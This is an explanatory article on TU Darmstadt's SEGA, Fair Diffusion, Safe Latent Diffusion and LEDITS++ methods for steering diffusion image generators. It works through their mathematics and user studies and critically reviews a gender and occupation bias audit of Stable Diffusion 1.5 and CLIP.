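# Semantic guidance and Fair Diffusion: TU Darmstadt's methods for steering image generators

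## How diffusion models make images, and where their bias can be corrected

Semantic guidance (SEGA) and Fair Diffusion are two methods for controlling text-to-image generators, programs that turn a written description into a picture. Kristian Kersting's machine learning lab at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany introduced both in 2023. SEGA changes chosen features of a picture while the generator is producing it. Fair Diffusion uses SEGA to set how often different groups of people, such as women and men, appear across many pictures of the same occupation. Both methods change the calculations that a diffusion model, a widely used kind of image generator, uses to turn random noise into a picture, and neither requires retraining the model.

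### From noise to a picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. In training, a program adds a known amount of random noise to a captioned picture, and a neural network tries to predict that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. The program then adjusts the network to reduce the squared error of its prediction. After training on very many pictures, the network can start from pure noise and estimate the noise to remove. Subtracting some of that estimate leaves something slightly more like the pictures in the training set.

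Predicting all the noise in one go is too hard, so the generator takes off a small portion, makes a new estimate and repeats. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness*, the journal version of the Fair Diffusion paper, write one step as

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \epsilon_t$$

where $z_t$ is the unfinished picture at step $t$ and $\epsilon_t$ is the portion of noise that the generator removes. (Working systems also rescale the values between steps.) Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, the developers of the generator Stable Diffusion, used 50 steps when they evaluated it, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*.

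A random number generator produces the initial noise, and a number called the seed determines its output. The same seed, prompt and settings give the same image, so a researcher can keep the seed fixed, change one thing and see how the image differs. However, Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023) note in *SEGA* that small changes to a prompt often produce a very different image, even when the user wanted only a single correction.

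Stable Diffusion runs this process on a compressed version of the picture. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved diffusion into the "latent space" of an autoencoder, a separate network that compresses pictures into fewer numbers and expands them again. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values. Its compressed form in Stable Diffusion has 16,384, a forty-eighth as many, and so does the noise estimate. A text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers called vectors, and cross-attention layers feed these into the diffusion network every time it estimates the noise.

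### Classifier-free guidance

To make the picture follow the prompt more closely, nearly all such systems use a technique that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, developed at Google. At each step the network makes two noise estimates for the same unfinished picture, one with the prompt and one without. The generator combines them:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}(z_t, c_p) = \epsilon(z_t) + s_g\,\big(\epsilon(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon(z_t)\big)$$

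The first term, $\epsilon(z_t)$, is the estimate without a prompt, and $\epsilon(z_t, c_p)$ is the estimate given the encoded prompt $c_p$. Subtracting the first from the second gives the prompt's contribution to each value. The guidance scale $s_g$ then multiplies this contribution.

At a scale of 0 the prompt has no effect, at 1 the formula gives the prompted estimate, and above 1 it overshoots that estimate. Suppose that for one of the 16,384 values the unprompted estimate is 0.2 and the prompted one is 0.3. A scale of 7 gives 0.2 + 7 × 0.1 = 0.9, well above both estimates. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual range as up to 20. Ho and Salimans wrote the formula as $(1+w)\,\epsilon(z_t, c_p) - w\,\epsilon(z_t)$, which is equivalent, with $w = s_g - 1$.

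Classifier-free guidance is so named because it replaced a method that needed a classifier. Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol had earlier steered diffusion models with a second network, an image classifier that had to be trained specially on noisy pictures. Ho and Salimans instead trained a single network to predict noise both with and without the condition, by blanking out the condition at random during training. The developers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 blanked out 10 percent of the captions.

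Ho and Salimans found that increasing the guidance scale improved image quality but reduced diversity, and they showed why in a toy example with three classes of points. As guidance grows, each class moves away from its neighbours and concentrates in a smaller region. *Generative Models* (2026) also reports that stronger guidance makes samples match the prompt better but vary less. Stronger guidance may well make a generator's firefighters more uniformly male, but Ho and Salimans measured general variety on a standard set of labelled photographs and did not count groups of people.

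The subtraction inside the brackets matters most for the Darmstadt methods, and it works for any text. If "glasses" replaces the prompt, the difference is a direction towards glasses, which SEGA can use to add glasses to the picture or remove them.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5, LAION-5B and CLIP

In *Fair Diffusion*, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) looked for bias in the images Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates, the images it was trained on, and the text encoder that processes the prompt. The developers of this 2022 model published its weights, so anyone could run and examine it. Two of them, Rombach and Esser, wrote in the model card that "white and western cultures are often set as the default", and linked this to training data with mostly English descriptions.

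That data came from LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.85 billion pairs of images and texts. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built it from Common Crawl, an archive of the web, by pairing images with their alt-text, the description a web page supplies for readers who cannot see the picture. Stable Diffusion learned from the 2.32 billion English pairs, then from smaller selections of high-resolution and attractive images. Schuhmann and colleagues tagged offensive material but left most of it in so that others could study it. They recommended the collection for academic research only and advised against building deployed systems on it without carefully examining those systems' biases. One co-author, Patrick Schramowski, belongs to the Darmstadt lab, so the lab was auditing a dataset that one of its members had helped make.

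CLIP, the third part, is a model from OpenAI that links texts and images. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how its image encoder and text encoder were trained together on 400 million captioned pictures. Each round of training used 32,768 pictures with their captions and adjusted the encoders to produce similar vectors for matching pairs and dissimilar vectors for every other combination. Stable Diffusion uses only the text encoder and keeps its weights frozen.

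The three parts of such a system overlap. Schuhmann and colleagues used a smaller version of CLIP to filter the pairs of text and pictures for LAION-5B, and discarded about 90 percent of some 50 billion candidates because the model scored their text and pictures as too dissimilar. CLIP's associations could therefore affect both which pictures the generator trains on and how it interprets prompts. Anyone can count the faces in LAION-5B, but OpenAI never released the 400 million pictures it trained CLIP on, so an auditor has to infer CLIP's biases from its behavior.

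### Three points of intervention

A developer can try to correct bias in the training data, during training, or at inference time, when somebody uses the finished model.

Nichol and colleagues, who built the image generator GLIDE at OpenAI, filtered their data before training. Friedrich and colleagues report that the filtered model remained biased and became worse at generalising. They also argue that each idea of fairness would require its own dataset and model, whereas large models are economical because they are trained once and reused.

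Intervening during training means changing what the network gets rewarded for. One approach trains an existing generator further, with an extra penalty that grows as the mix of people in its output departs from a target. Others use reinforcement learning, or learn a special "fair" token to insert into prompts. Friedrich and colleagues object that these methods take a lot of computation, memory and time, and that nobody can apply them on the spot. Their objection leaves open whether a model retrained once, properly, would give better results.

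Safe Latent Diffusion, an earlier method from the same lab, works at inference time. The user, or the company that runs the service, adjusts the guidance and leaves the weights unchanged. The adjustment takes little compute and is reversible, so whoever controls the software can also leave it out. Stable Diffusion came with a safety checker that withholds indecent pictures after the model has made them, but Schramowski and colleagues found that the picture site Lexica generated images the checker would have stopped. Friedrich and colleagues think that developers may eventually have to remove bias from every component, and they offer their method for use in the meantime rather than as a full substitute for the other two.

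### Statistical parity

None of this can begin without some idea of what an unbiased set of pictures would look like. Friedrich and colleagues adopt a definition from earlier work on algorithmic fairness, statistical parity, and write it as

$$P(x, y=1 \mid a=1) = P(x, y=1 \mid a=0)$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y=1$ means that it carries the label in question, such as "firefighter", and $a$ is a protected attribute, such as gender, with two values. The working rule that they take from this is simpler: each group should appear equally often. They generated 250 pictures for every occupation, so parity for "firefighter" would mean 125 with a female-appearing person and 125 with a male-appearing one. ("Appearing" because a classifier sorts the faces by looks, and looks do not settle anyone's gender.)

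Read literally, the formula requires the label to be equally common in both groups, whereas the working rule requires the groups to have equal shares within each occupation. The two agree only if the groups are the same size overall. If a collection has 1,000 pictures of men and 200 of women, and a tenth of each show firefighters, it satisfies the formula but not the working rule, because it has 100 male firefighters and 20 female ones. Friedrich and colleagues use the working rule in their measurements.

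Even then, parity is a modest standard, because all 125 of the women could be white and under thirty. A developer can extend the rule to more attributes, but the attributes may interfere with one another, and each has to be something that people can name, measure and separate from the rest.

Parity is one of several definitions of fairness, and they can conflict. Some users might want the pictures to match the actual share of women among firefighters in their country, which would be far from half. Others might want to over-represent women for a while, for example in advertising, to draw attention to discrimination. Friedrich and colleagues discuss both alternatives without endorsing either, and chose parity to have something to measure against. *FairGen* (2025), which introduces a later guidance method for reaching any chosen mix of groups, treats the choice of mix as out of scope because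 a fair distribution may depend on the use.

### From Safe Latent Diffusion to Fair Diffusion

The lab worked on pornography and violence in generated images before it turned to group proportions. Patrick Schramowski, Manuel Brack, Björn Deiseroth and Kersting put Safe Latent Diffusion online in November 2022 and published it at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2023. One of their experiments tested for bias. They gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "body" preceded by a nationality or similar term for each of 50 countries, and made 100 pictures for each. Over 75 percent of the pictures for Japan contained explicit nudity, against an average of 35 percent. Of the 100 training images closest to "japanese body", 90 were explicit, against an average of 22 across countries. The researchers chose an ambiguous phrase on purpose to bring out the model's associations, so the figures don't measure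 how often an ordinary request produces unwanted nudity.

Their remedy adds a third noise estimate to the two that classifier-free guidance needs. This estimate is based on a list of 20 unwanted concepts, including hate, nudity, blood, weapons and cruelty. At each step, the method compares it with the prompted estimate, finds the values where the prompt seems to be steering the image towards the listed concepts, and pushes those values in the opposite direction. It makes no changes in the first steps, to preserve the picture's composition. Users can edit the list, but the method only suppresses the listed concepts as a single group.

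SEGA drops that restriction by letting the user supply any number of concepts and push the picture towards or away from each. Brack, Felix Friedrich, Dominik Hintersdorf, Lukas Struppek, Schramowski and Kersting presented the paper at the NeurIPS conference in December 2023. Fair Diffusion applies SEGA to descriptions of people, which are "female person" and "male person" in the main experiment, and picks the direction at random for each picture. The same six researchers wrote it with Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face, and Friedrich was the first author.

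The lab put a first version of SEGA online in December 2022. The preprint of Fair Diffusion, which builds on SEGA, appeared in February 2023, ten months before the SEGA conference paper. The journal *AI and Ethics* received Fair Diffusion in August 2023 and published it online on 1 August 2024, under a new title that begins with "auditing". The printed issue is dated 2025, so the article is also cited as Friedrich and colleagues (2025).

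Brack's doctoral dissertation, *Instructing Generative Image Models* (2025), groups the methods by purpose. Its reviewers were Kersting and Björn Ommer, a co-author of the latent diffusion paper. The dissertation places SEGA among the tools for semantic control, alongside a method for editing real photographs, and presents Safe Latent Diffusion and Fair Diffusion as ways for users to reduce unsafe and biased pictures. In Brack's view, both the ethical problems and the ordinary frustrations of trying to get the right picture arise because a text prompt alone gives people too little control over what the model produces.

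## Steering a single image with semantic guidance

A user might generate a portrait and then want the same person with glasses. Adding "wearing glasses" to the prompt may well produce a different person. With SEGA, the user keeps the prompt and the seed and supplies "glasses" separately as an edit concept, a short text describing what SEGA should strengthen or weaken in the image. Brack and colleagues started from "a portrait of a king", removed "male", added "female" and got a queen.

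### One step of the calculation

At every step the generator already makes one noise estimate without a prompt and one with it. SEGA makes another for the encoded edit concept $c_e$ and subtracts the unprompted estimate:

$$\psi = \epsilon(z_t, c_e) - \epsilon(z_t)$$

To remove the concept instead of adding it, SEGA flips the sign of $\psi$. It then keeps only the values of $\psi$ that are largest in absolute size. A threshold $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 determines how many it discards, so a threshold of 0.95 sets the smallest 95 percent to zero. SEGA multiplies the remaining values by an edit scale $s_e$ and adds them to the ordinary guidance:

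$$\bar{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t) + s_g\big(\epsilon(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon(z_t)\big) + \mu\psi, \qquad \mu = \begin{cases} s_e & \text{where } |\psi| \ge \eta_\lambda \\ 0 & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

Here $\eta_\lambda$ is the absolute size at the cut-off. With several concepts, SEGA adds one $\mu\psi$ term for each.

The table shows one step worked out for an invented picture of five values, with a prompt scale of 7, a threshold of 0.8 and an edit scale of 5.

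| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 | Value 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted estimate | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Prompted estimate | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Result of ordinary guidance | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| Concept difference $\psi$ | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.02 |
| Largest fifth of $\psi$, times 5 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Final estimate | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.9 | −0.2 | 0.7 |

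Only the third value changes. If the user had asked to remove the concept, SEGA would have subtracted 4.5 and the third value would have been −4.1.

Brack and colleagues found that 1 to 5 percent of the values in Stable Diffusion's noise estimate were enough for most edits. When they plotted the values that SEGA kept for "glasses", these clustered where the glasses appeared in the picture. Mingi Kwon and colleagues had earlier argued that noise estimates were unsuitable for this sort of editing. They instead trained an extra component for each concept, and the training took minutes.

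The method has a partial mathematical justification. If the noise estimates were exact, subtracting $\psi$ would move the unfinished picture in the direction that most quickly raises $\log p(c_e \mid z_t)$, the log-probability of the concept given the picture. Brack and colleagues acknowledge that SEGA is not guaranteed to work, because a neural network's estimates are not exact.

Keeping only the largest values may also favor some edits over others. In *Deconstructing Guidance*, Jeong, Sohn and colleagues (2026) found that a similar difference, between the noise estimates for two prompts, is large on objects and small on backgrounds. If SEGA's differences follow the same pattern, most of the few values kept for a background edit could fall on the object in front. Jeong and colleagues edit backgrounds by selecting the small values and multiplying them by 20 to 40.

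### Scale, threshold, warm-up and momentum

The edit scale controls how strongly the concept shows. Brack and colleagues recommend 3 or 4 for delicate changes and found they could often go above 20 without spoiling the picture. If the concept is faint or missing, the scale is probably too low.

The threshold controls how much of the picture can change. Small edits work well with a threshold of 0.95 or more. At 0.95, about 820 of Stable Diffusion's 16,384 values can change. Turning a photograph into a painting affects the whole picture, so it needs a threshold between 0.8 and 0.9. If the threshold is too low, the edit spreads to things the user wanted to keep, and if it is too high, the edit may be incomplete.

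SEGA can also delay the edit for some steps, called the warm-up. The generator sets the layout of a picture early and refines details later, so a warm-up of 15 steps or more mostly preserves the composition. Changing the composition requires a shorter warm-up, perhaps 5 steps. The user can lengthen the warm-up if the edit rearranges the picture, or shorten it if the picture barely changes.

Momentum speeds up changes that keep going in the same direction. SEGA maintains a running average $\nu_t$ of the edit term $\gamma_t$ and adds a fraction $s_m$ of it at each step:

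$$\gamma_t = \mu\psi + s_m \nu_t, \qquad \nu_{t+1} = \beta_m \nu_t + (1 - \beta_m)\gamma_t$$

The average starts at zero, $s_m$ lies between 0 and 1, and a $\beta_m$ closer to 1 makes the average change more slowly. With the 4.5 from the toy example, $s_m = 0.3$ and $\beta_m = 0.6$, the average after one step is 0.4 × 4.5 = 1.8, so the next step adds an extra 0.3 × 1.8 = 0.54. SEGA also builds up this average during the warm-up, so a late edit starts out stronger. Most edits work without momentum, so a user can leave it at zero unless a long warm-up makes the edit too weak.

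An example in Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* uses the same momentum values with a warm-up of 10 steps, scales from 4 to 5.4 and thresholds from 0.925 to 0.99. These are reasonable starting points for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but finding the right settings for a given picture still takes some trial and error.

SEGA slows generation down because each edit concept requires another pass through the network. The SEGA paper's introduction describes the method as "calculated within a single forward pass", but according to the appendix, the program makes one pass for each concept. Ordinary guidance takes two passes per step, so adding two edit concepts brings the total to four and roughly doubles the work. Running the passes as a batch saves some time but doesn't reduce the amount of computation.

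### Robustness, uniqueness, monotonicity and isolation

Brack and colleagues attribute four properties to SEGA's edit directions, and support them largely with example pictures.

The TU Darmstadt researchers use "robustness" to mean that a concept can be fitted into very different images. They guided several pictures in different styles towards "glasses" without describing how anyone should wear them, and the generator placed the glasses plausibly each time. The pictures demonstrate this well, but they don't show how often the method fails.

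Uniqueness means that SEGA can calculate a direction once and reuse it. The researchers computed a direction for "glasses" on one face and added it while generating other images, including a drawing, and the glasses appeared. This worked only when the pictures shared a seed and had a similar composition. In another set of six pictures, the stored direction added glasses to only three, though it did no visible damage. Recalculating the direction for the other three added the glasses there too. A user therefore can't build a general library of directions and has to run the extra passes again for each new seed.

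The researchers support monotonicity, the claim that a higher scale gives a stronger effect, with example images. In a row of faces, smiles widen as the scale rises and turn to frowns as it goes negative. In another set, the people, the trees or both gradually disappear from a crowded boulevard. These examples suggest that the scale is a usable control, but the researchers did not measure how evenly the effect changes with it.

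Isolation means that edits don't interfere with one another. Each concept changes only a few percent of the values, so two concepts will often change different ones, as with glasses and a hat, which occupy different parts of a portrait. Edits to the same part, such as a beard and a smile, are more likely to interfere. Isolation is the only property that Brack and colleagues tested with a count, in their study of faces.

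### The face study

The researchers generated 250 faces from the prompt "an image of the face of a random person", each with a different seed, and edited ten attributes. They tested each edit only on faces that lacked the attribute, which left 243 faces for glasses and 135 for beards. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then answered questions such as "Is the person wearing glasses?" with yes, no or "cannot tell". Three people labeled each attribute of each image, and a label counted when at least two agreed. Every batch of 28 questions included three real photographs as a check, and the researchers discarded batches with wrong answers to these.

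The researchers first tried to automate the labeling, but a classifier that was over 95 percent accurate on real celebrity photographs was less than 20 percent accurate on some attributes of the generated faces. Researchers who use a classifier to count groups in generated images should therefore first check its accuracy on such images.

SEGA added the requested attribute in 95.0 percent of cases. It succeeded every time with glasses and with perceived gender, the attribute that matters most for Fair Diffusion, but only 82.1 percent of the time with baldness. The researchers think that removing long hair, which takes up much of a portrait, needed stronger settings. Adding bangs worked 82.7 percent of the time, perhaps because some of the workers did not know the word. SEGA removed attributes successfully in 92.1 percent of cases, although the 100 percent rate for glasses is based on only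 six faces.

These rates exclude images on which the workers disagreed. For added attributes, they agreed 96.5 percent of the time, so counting every disagreement as a failure would lower the success rate from 95.0 percent to about 92 percent, which is still high. A bigger limitation is that the study counted an edit as a success whenever the attribute appeared, so the rates do not measure how often the person otherwise stayed the same.

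To test whether edits stay isolated from one another, the researchers applied four at once. In a sample of 55 faces, glasses, a smile, curls and a beard appeared together in 90.7 percent of cases. A second combination removed a smile and added makeup, a hat and a female appearance. In a sample of 45 faces, all four of these edits succeeded in 75.6 percent of cases. Brack and colleagues conclude that the edits do not interfere, because each one succeeded about as often as before.

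The second combination fits that conclusion less well. Hats succeeded 99.0 percent of the time alone and 88.6 percent in the combination, but the study used so few faces that this drop amounts to about five failures. The individual failure rates add up to only 16 percent, so all four edits should have succeeded together in at least 84 percent of cases. Perhaps the joint figure counts a lack of agreement as failure. The edits can still work together in most pictures, but the study is too small to rule out some interference.

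Brack and colleagues also checked image quality with FID, a score that compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones, where lower is better. FID fell from 117.73 before editing to 59.86 afterwards, and they found that SEGA often removed odd flaws from the faces. However, FID tends to be higher for small sets, so this comparison is fair only if the edited and unedited sets had the same number of images.

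### Rival methods and inappropriate prompts

In a second user study, the researchers compared SEGA with three other ways of editing generated images. Composable Diffusion adds the guidance from several prompts. Prompt-to-Prompt changes the cross-attention layers, which link words to parts of the picture. Disentanglement searches for a suitable mix of two text encodings. They tuned every method on seeds below 100 and tested it on seeds from 100 upwards, so nobody could pick out the best pictures.

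| Success rate (%) | SEGA | Composable Diffusion | Prompt-to-Prompt | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several edits at once | 80.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| Small changes | 90.9 | 72.0 | 68.0 | 65.4 |
| Change of style | 90.0 | 100.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| Removing objects | 30.0 | 35.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 72.7 | 60.5 | 43.3 | 41.4 |

SEGA's lead over Composable Diffusion comes almost entirely from combining edits. Without that category, SEGA would average 70.3 percent and Composable Diffusion 69.0 percent. Both methods were poor at removing objects and often only reduced their number. Most of the rates are multiples of 5, which suggests about 20 pictures per category, so the gap between 30 and 35 percent would be a single picture.

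When SEGA and Composable Diffusion both made the edit successfully, people judged SEGA's version closer to the original image in 83 percent of pairs and Composable Diffusion's version closer in 13 percent.

The remaining test used prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, taken from the work on Safe Latent Diffusion. Brack and colleagues used SEGA to steer away from the same list of unwanted concepts as that work, and measured the results with two automatic classifiers. The rate of inappropriate images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 0.38 to 0.11, and the rate for sexual content fell from 0.29 to 0.04. For DeepFloyd-IF, a generator that works directly on pixels, the overall rate fell from 0.38 to 0.15.

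These are large reductions, but some prompts still produced inappropriate images. In batches of 25 prompts, the expected maximum fell only from 0.97 to 0.68. The researchers chose SEGA's settings to match a strong version of Safe Latent Diffusion, so the test shows only that the general method can do the specialized one's job, not that it does it better. They point out that a user could equally steer towards inappropriate material.

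### Real photographs and LEDITS++

A photograph from a camera has no seed, so SEGA has no generation process to steer. *LEDITS++* (Brack, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023) solved this by constructing a generation process for the photograph.

Many generators add a little fresh noise after each denoising step. If $m_t$ is the picture that the network's estimate leads to, $r_t$ the fresh noise and $\sigma_t$ its strength, the next picture is

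$$x_{t-1} = m_t + \sigma_t r_t$$

with $t$ counting down to the finished picture $x_0$. LEDITS++ first makes a series of increasingly noisy copies of the photograph. For each neighboring pair it then works out the fresh noise that would lead from the noisier copy to the cleaner one:

$$r_t = \frac{x_{t-1} - m_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Running the process again with these stored values recreates the photograph. If the user adds SEGA-style guidance during this second run, any difference from the photograph comes from the edit.

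LEDITS++ also selects more accurately where to make changes. SEGA's threshold selects values in fine detail, but some may be in the wrong place. The cross-attention layers locate the concept more reliably, but only on a coarse 16-by-16 grid. LEDITS++ changes only the values that both methods select. On a standard set of photographs with outlined objects, the combined selection matched the outlines better than either method's selection alone.

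LEDITS++ took 1.78 seconds per edit with Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 10.36 seconds for an earlier method that also reconstructs the photograph exactly. Imagic, which retrains the model for each photograph, took 350 seconds. On a benchmark of 100 photographs with written instructions, people judged 75 percent of the LEDITS++ edits successful, against 55 percent for Imagic on the same generator. LEDITS++ reached 84 percent with the stronger generator SD-XL. Imagic scored 83 percent with Imagen, a Google model that the lab could not run itself.

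The quality of the generator matters about as much as the editing method. Brack and colleagues could not edit a giraffe into a sitting pose because the generator could not produce a sitting giraffe. LEDITS++ may also replace the subject of a photograph. Given the prompt "a standing cat", it can return a different cat, whereas Imagic tends to keep the cat but change the background.

### SEGA on current generators

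The SEGA paper covers Stable Diffusion 1.5, DeepFloyd-IF and Paella, generators from 2022 and 2023. Its method should work with any model that uses classifier-free guidance, but newer models differ in important ways.

Many of them predict a velocity instead of noise. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) describes such models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which still combines a prompted and an unprompted prediction in the usual way. The unfinished picture is a mixture $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$ of the clean picture and noise, and the velocity is $v = \epsilon - x_0$, so $\epsilon = x_t + (1-t)v$. When SEGA subtracts two estimates for the same unfinished picture, $x_t$ cancels, and the difference in noise is $(1-t)$ times the difference in velocity. The same values would therefore pass the threshold, but the edit scale would need adjusting.

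That is only a theoretical argument. *Coupled Guidance for Flow Matching* (2026) cautions that training-free guidance methods do not transfer trivially to models of this kind, but Jeong and colleagues got their related method to work on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1. LEDITS++ would need more adaptation than SEGA because its coarse selection comes from cross-attention layers, whereas Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium processes text and image together in joint attention.

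Distilled models pose a more basic problem. FLUX.1-dev was trained to reproduce the guided result in a single pass, so it no longer makes the unprompted estimate that SEGA subtracts. A developer could try subtracting the predictions for two different prompts, as Jeong and colleagues do. Other models finish in very few steps. Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a version of the image editor Fibo 2.0 that uses no classifier-free guidance and takes four steps, one fewer than SEGA's shortest recommended warm-up.

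SEGA needs the model's noise estimates at every step, so customers of closed services that return only finished pictures can't use it. The company running the model could still build it into the service.

Hugging Face includes SEGA in diffusers, its library for running image generators, but has deprecated it, according to the documentation page *Semantic Guidance*. SEGA still works, but Hugging Face no longer tests it or accepts changes to it, and advises anyone with problems to install an older version of the library. Hugging Face's *LEDITS++* page lists versions only for Stable Diffusion and SD-XL. Because of changes elsewhere in the library, these versions no longer guarantee an exact reconstruction of the photograph, but the page links to separate code that does.

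Newer models such as FLUX.3 Image Klein and Qwen-Image 2.1 can edit a user's own picture. For someone who only wants to add glasses to a portrait, that is probably easier than tuning SEGA. SEGA still lets users set a separate numerical strength for each concept, and a program can reverse the direction of the guidance from one picture to the next.

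## Auditing Stable Diffusion for gender and occupation bias

Before setting how often women and men appear, a developer has to know how often they appear without correction. For each occupation, Friedrich and colleagues counted the women and men in images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 and in its training images. They also tested CLIP for associations between groups of people and kinds of work. They call it bias amplification when the generated images of an occupation are more skewed toward one gender than the training images.

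### How the audit works

The researchers used the same sentence throughout, "A photo of the face of a [occupation]", and filled in each of some 150 occupations.

1. They used CLIP to search the English part of LAION-5B and kept pictures of recognizable faces whose similarity to the sentence was above 0.27, which came to 1.83 million. They set this threshold by trial, aiming low enough to include pictures of the less common gender.
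2. They generated 250 pictures per occupation from the same sentence, or 37,500 in all.
3. They ran a classifier called FairFace on both collections to label each face male or female.
4. For each occupation, they compared the share of women in the two collections. If the shares were within 4 percentage points, they said that the generator reflected the training data. Otherwise it amplified the imbalance if its share was further from an even split, and mitigated it if its share was closer.

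If women appear in 30 percent of the training images for an occupation, a share of 27 percent in the generated images would count as reflection, 20 percent as amplification and 40 percent as mitigation.

### What the counts showed

The training pictures follow familiar stereotypes, with more women in caregiving and the arts and fewer in science and engineering. The researchers chose the occupations for these four fields by hand, and some choices are odd, such as clerks and claims appraisers in science and coaches in caregiving. Only about 5 percent of all the occupations, including teacher, were close to balanced in the training data.

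Of 150 occupations, Stable Diffusion amplified the gender imbalance in its training data for 84 (56 percent), reflected it for 33 (22 percent) and mitigated it for 33 (22 percent). Mostly female and mostly male occupations would cancel out in an average over the whole list, so Friedrich and colleagues divided it into the 64 occupations with more women in the training data and the 86 others. In both groups, the median for the generated pictures was further from an even split than the median for the training pictures.

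The results varied a good deal by occupation. The imbalance for coaches was about the same in the generated images as in the training data, and for designers it was smaller. For aides, it was also smaller but switched direction.

Friedrich and colleagues cite firefighters as an example of bias amplification, but their explanation contradicts itself. They say women are more common among the generated firefighters than in the training data, and call this a stronger bias. But they also describe the generated firefighters as strongly male-biased, and having more women in a mostly male set would make the bias weaker. Their 2023 preprint contains the same sentence, so it's best to leave firefighters out of the evidence.

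Some of the 150 verdicts are probably due to chance. If a generator showed women half the time, the share of women in a sample of 250 pictures would differ from 50% by more than 4 points nearly a fifth of the time. The sampling error is smaller for very lopsided occupations. Chance would push most occupations towards mitigation about as often as towards amplification, so it can't easily explain why amplification was two and a half times as common.

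### Associations in CLIP

For CLIP, Friedrich and colleagues used the image Embedding Association Test, which Steed and Caliskan had developed for other image models. It measures how similar two pictures are by the cosine of the angle between their CLIP vectors. For a picture of a person $w$, a set of science pictures $A$ and a set of arts pictures $B$, the test calculates

$$s(w,A,B) = \text{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a) - \text{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

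A positive $s$ means the person's picture is closer to science than to the arts. The effect size is the average $s$ for men minus the average for women, divided by the standard deviation of $s$ over everybody. The p-value is the share of random regroupings of the same people that produce a larger difference.

| Groups of people | Kinds of picture | Pictures per group | Effect size | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
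| Men / women | Science / arts | 40 | 0.63 | 0.003 |
| Men / women | Engineering / caregiving | 40 | 0.57 | 0.005 |
| Men / women | Career / family | 40 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| White men / Black women | Science / arts | 3 | 1.48 | 0.05 |
| White men / Black women | Engineering / caregiving | 3 | 1.57 | 0.05 |
| White men / Black women | Career / family | 3 | 0.99 | 0.1 |

The first three rows are reasonable evidence that CLIP links men with science, engineering and careers. The researchers conclude from the other three that race makes the gender bias stronger, and they describe all six results as highly significant. This is too strong, because with three pictures per group, one unusual photograph could change the result. Six pictures can form two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the p-value can only change in steps of 0.05, and the last result misses the researchers' own cut-off. Their comparisons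 of pleasant and unpleasant pictures are somewhat stronger evidence. CLIP placed African American faces closer to the unpleasant pictures than European American faces, with an effect size of 1.66 and a p-value of 0.002, though this test also had only six faces per group.

The test also covers only CLIP's image encoder, whereas Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder. The text encoder probably has similar associations, since OpenAI trained the two together.

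### Does the generator amplify its training data?

A model learns to imitate its training data, so it is puzzling that it should exaggerate the imbalances there. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, argue that most of the apparent amplification comes from comparing the wrong pictures. If $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and $T$ the percentage in the training pictures, they define amplification as

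$$A = |G-50| - |T-50|$$

In the paper's main example, women appear in 25 percent of the training pictures of engineers and 10 percent of the generated ones, an amplification of 15 points. But only some of the training captions mention the person's gender. Women appear in 40 percent of the pictures whose captions do and 10 percent of the rest. The prompt "A photo of the face of an engineer" doesn't mention gender, so the fair comparison is with the captions that don't either. Women appear in 10 percent of those training pictures and 10 percent of the generated ones, so the amplification is zero.

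The difference arises because caption writers tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, captions gave the gender for 68 percent of the pictures of female mechanics and 30 percent of the pictures of male mechanics. The model is therefore trained on many pictures of women labeled "female mechanic", while the word "mechanic" on its own mostly accompanies pictures of men.

Captions also differ from prompts in other ways. Many captions with the word "president" are about the president of a company or a club, but Stable Diffusion generates heads of state, often American ones, when given only that word. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also ran the comparison with only the 500 captions per occupation that were most similar to the prompt. They covered 62 occupations and generated 500 pictures for each occupation and prompt. The table gives the average amplification for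 Stable Diffusion 1.5 in percentage points.

| Training captions used | "A photo of the face of a [occupation]" | Average of four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Any that mention the occupation | 10.87 | 12.07 |
| Those without gender words | 6.76 | 7.97 |
| Those most similar to the prompt | 4.01 | 6.01 |
| Both restrictions | 1.55 | 3.59 |

The Fair Diffusion audit used the first prompt, for which the two restrictions remove about 86 percent of the amplification. They work less well for "A portrait photo of a [occupation]", where 7.29 points remain. Seshadri and colleagues also prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the training captions. Amplification was only 0.68 points, or 2.05 for captions without gender words. Both figures are small but statistically different from zero, so the mismatch in wording explains most of the effect but perhaps not all of it.

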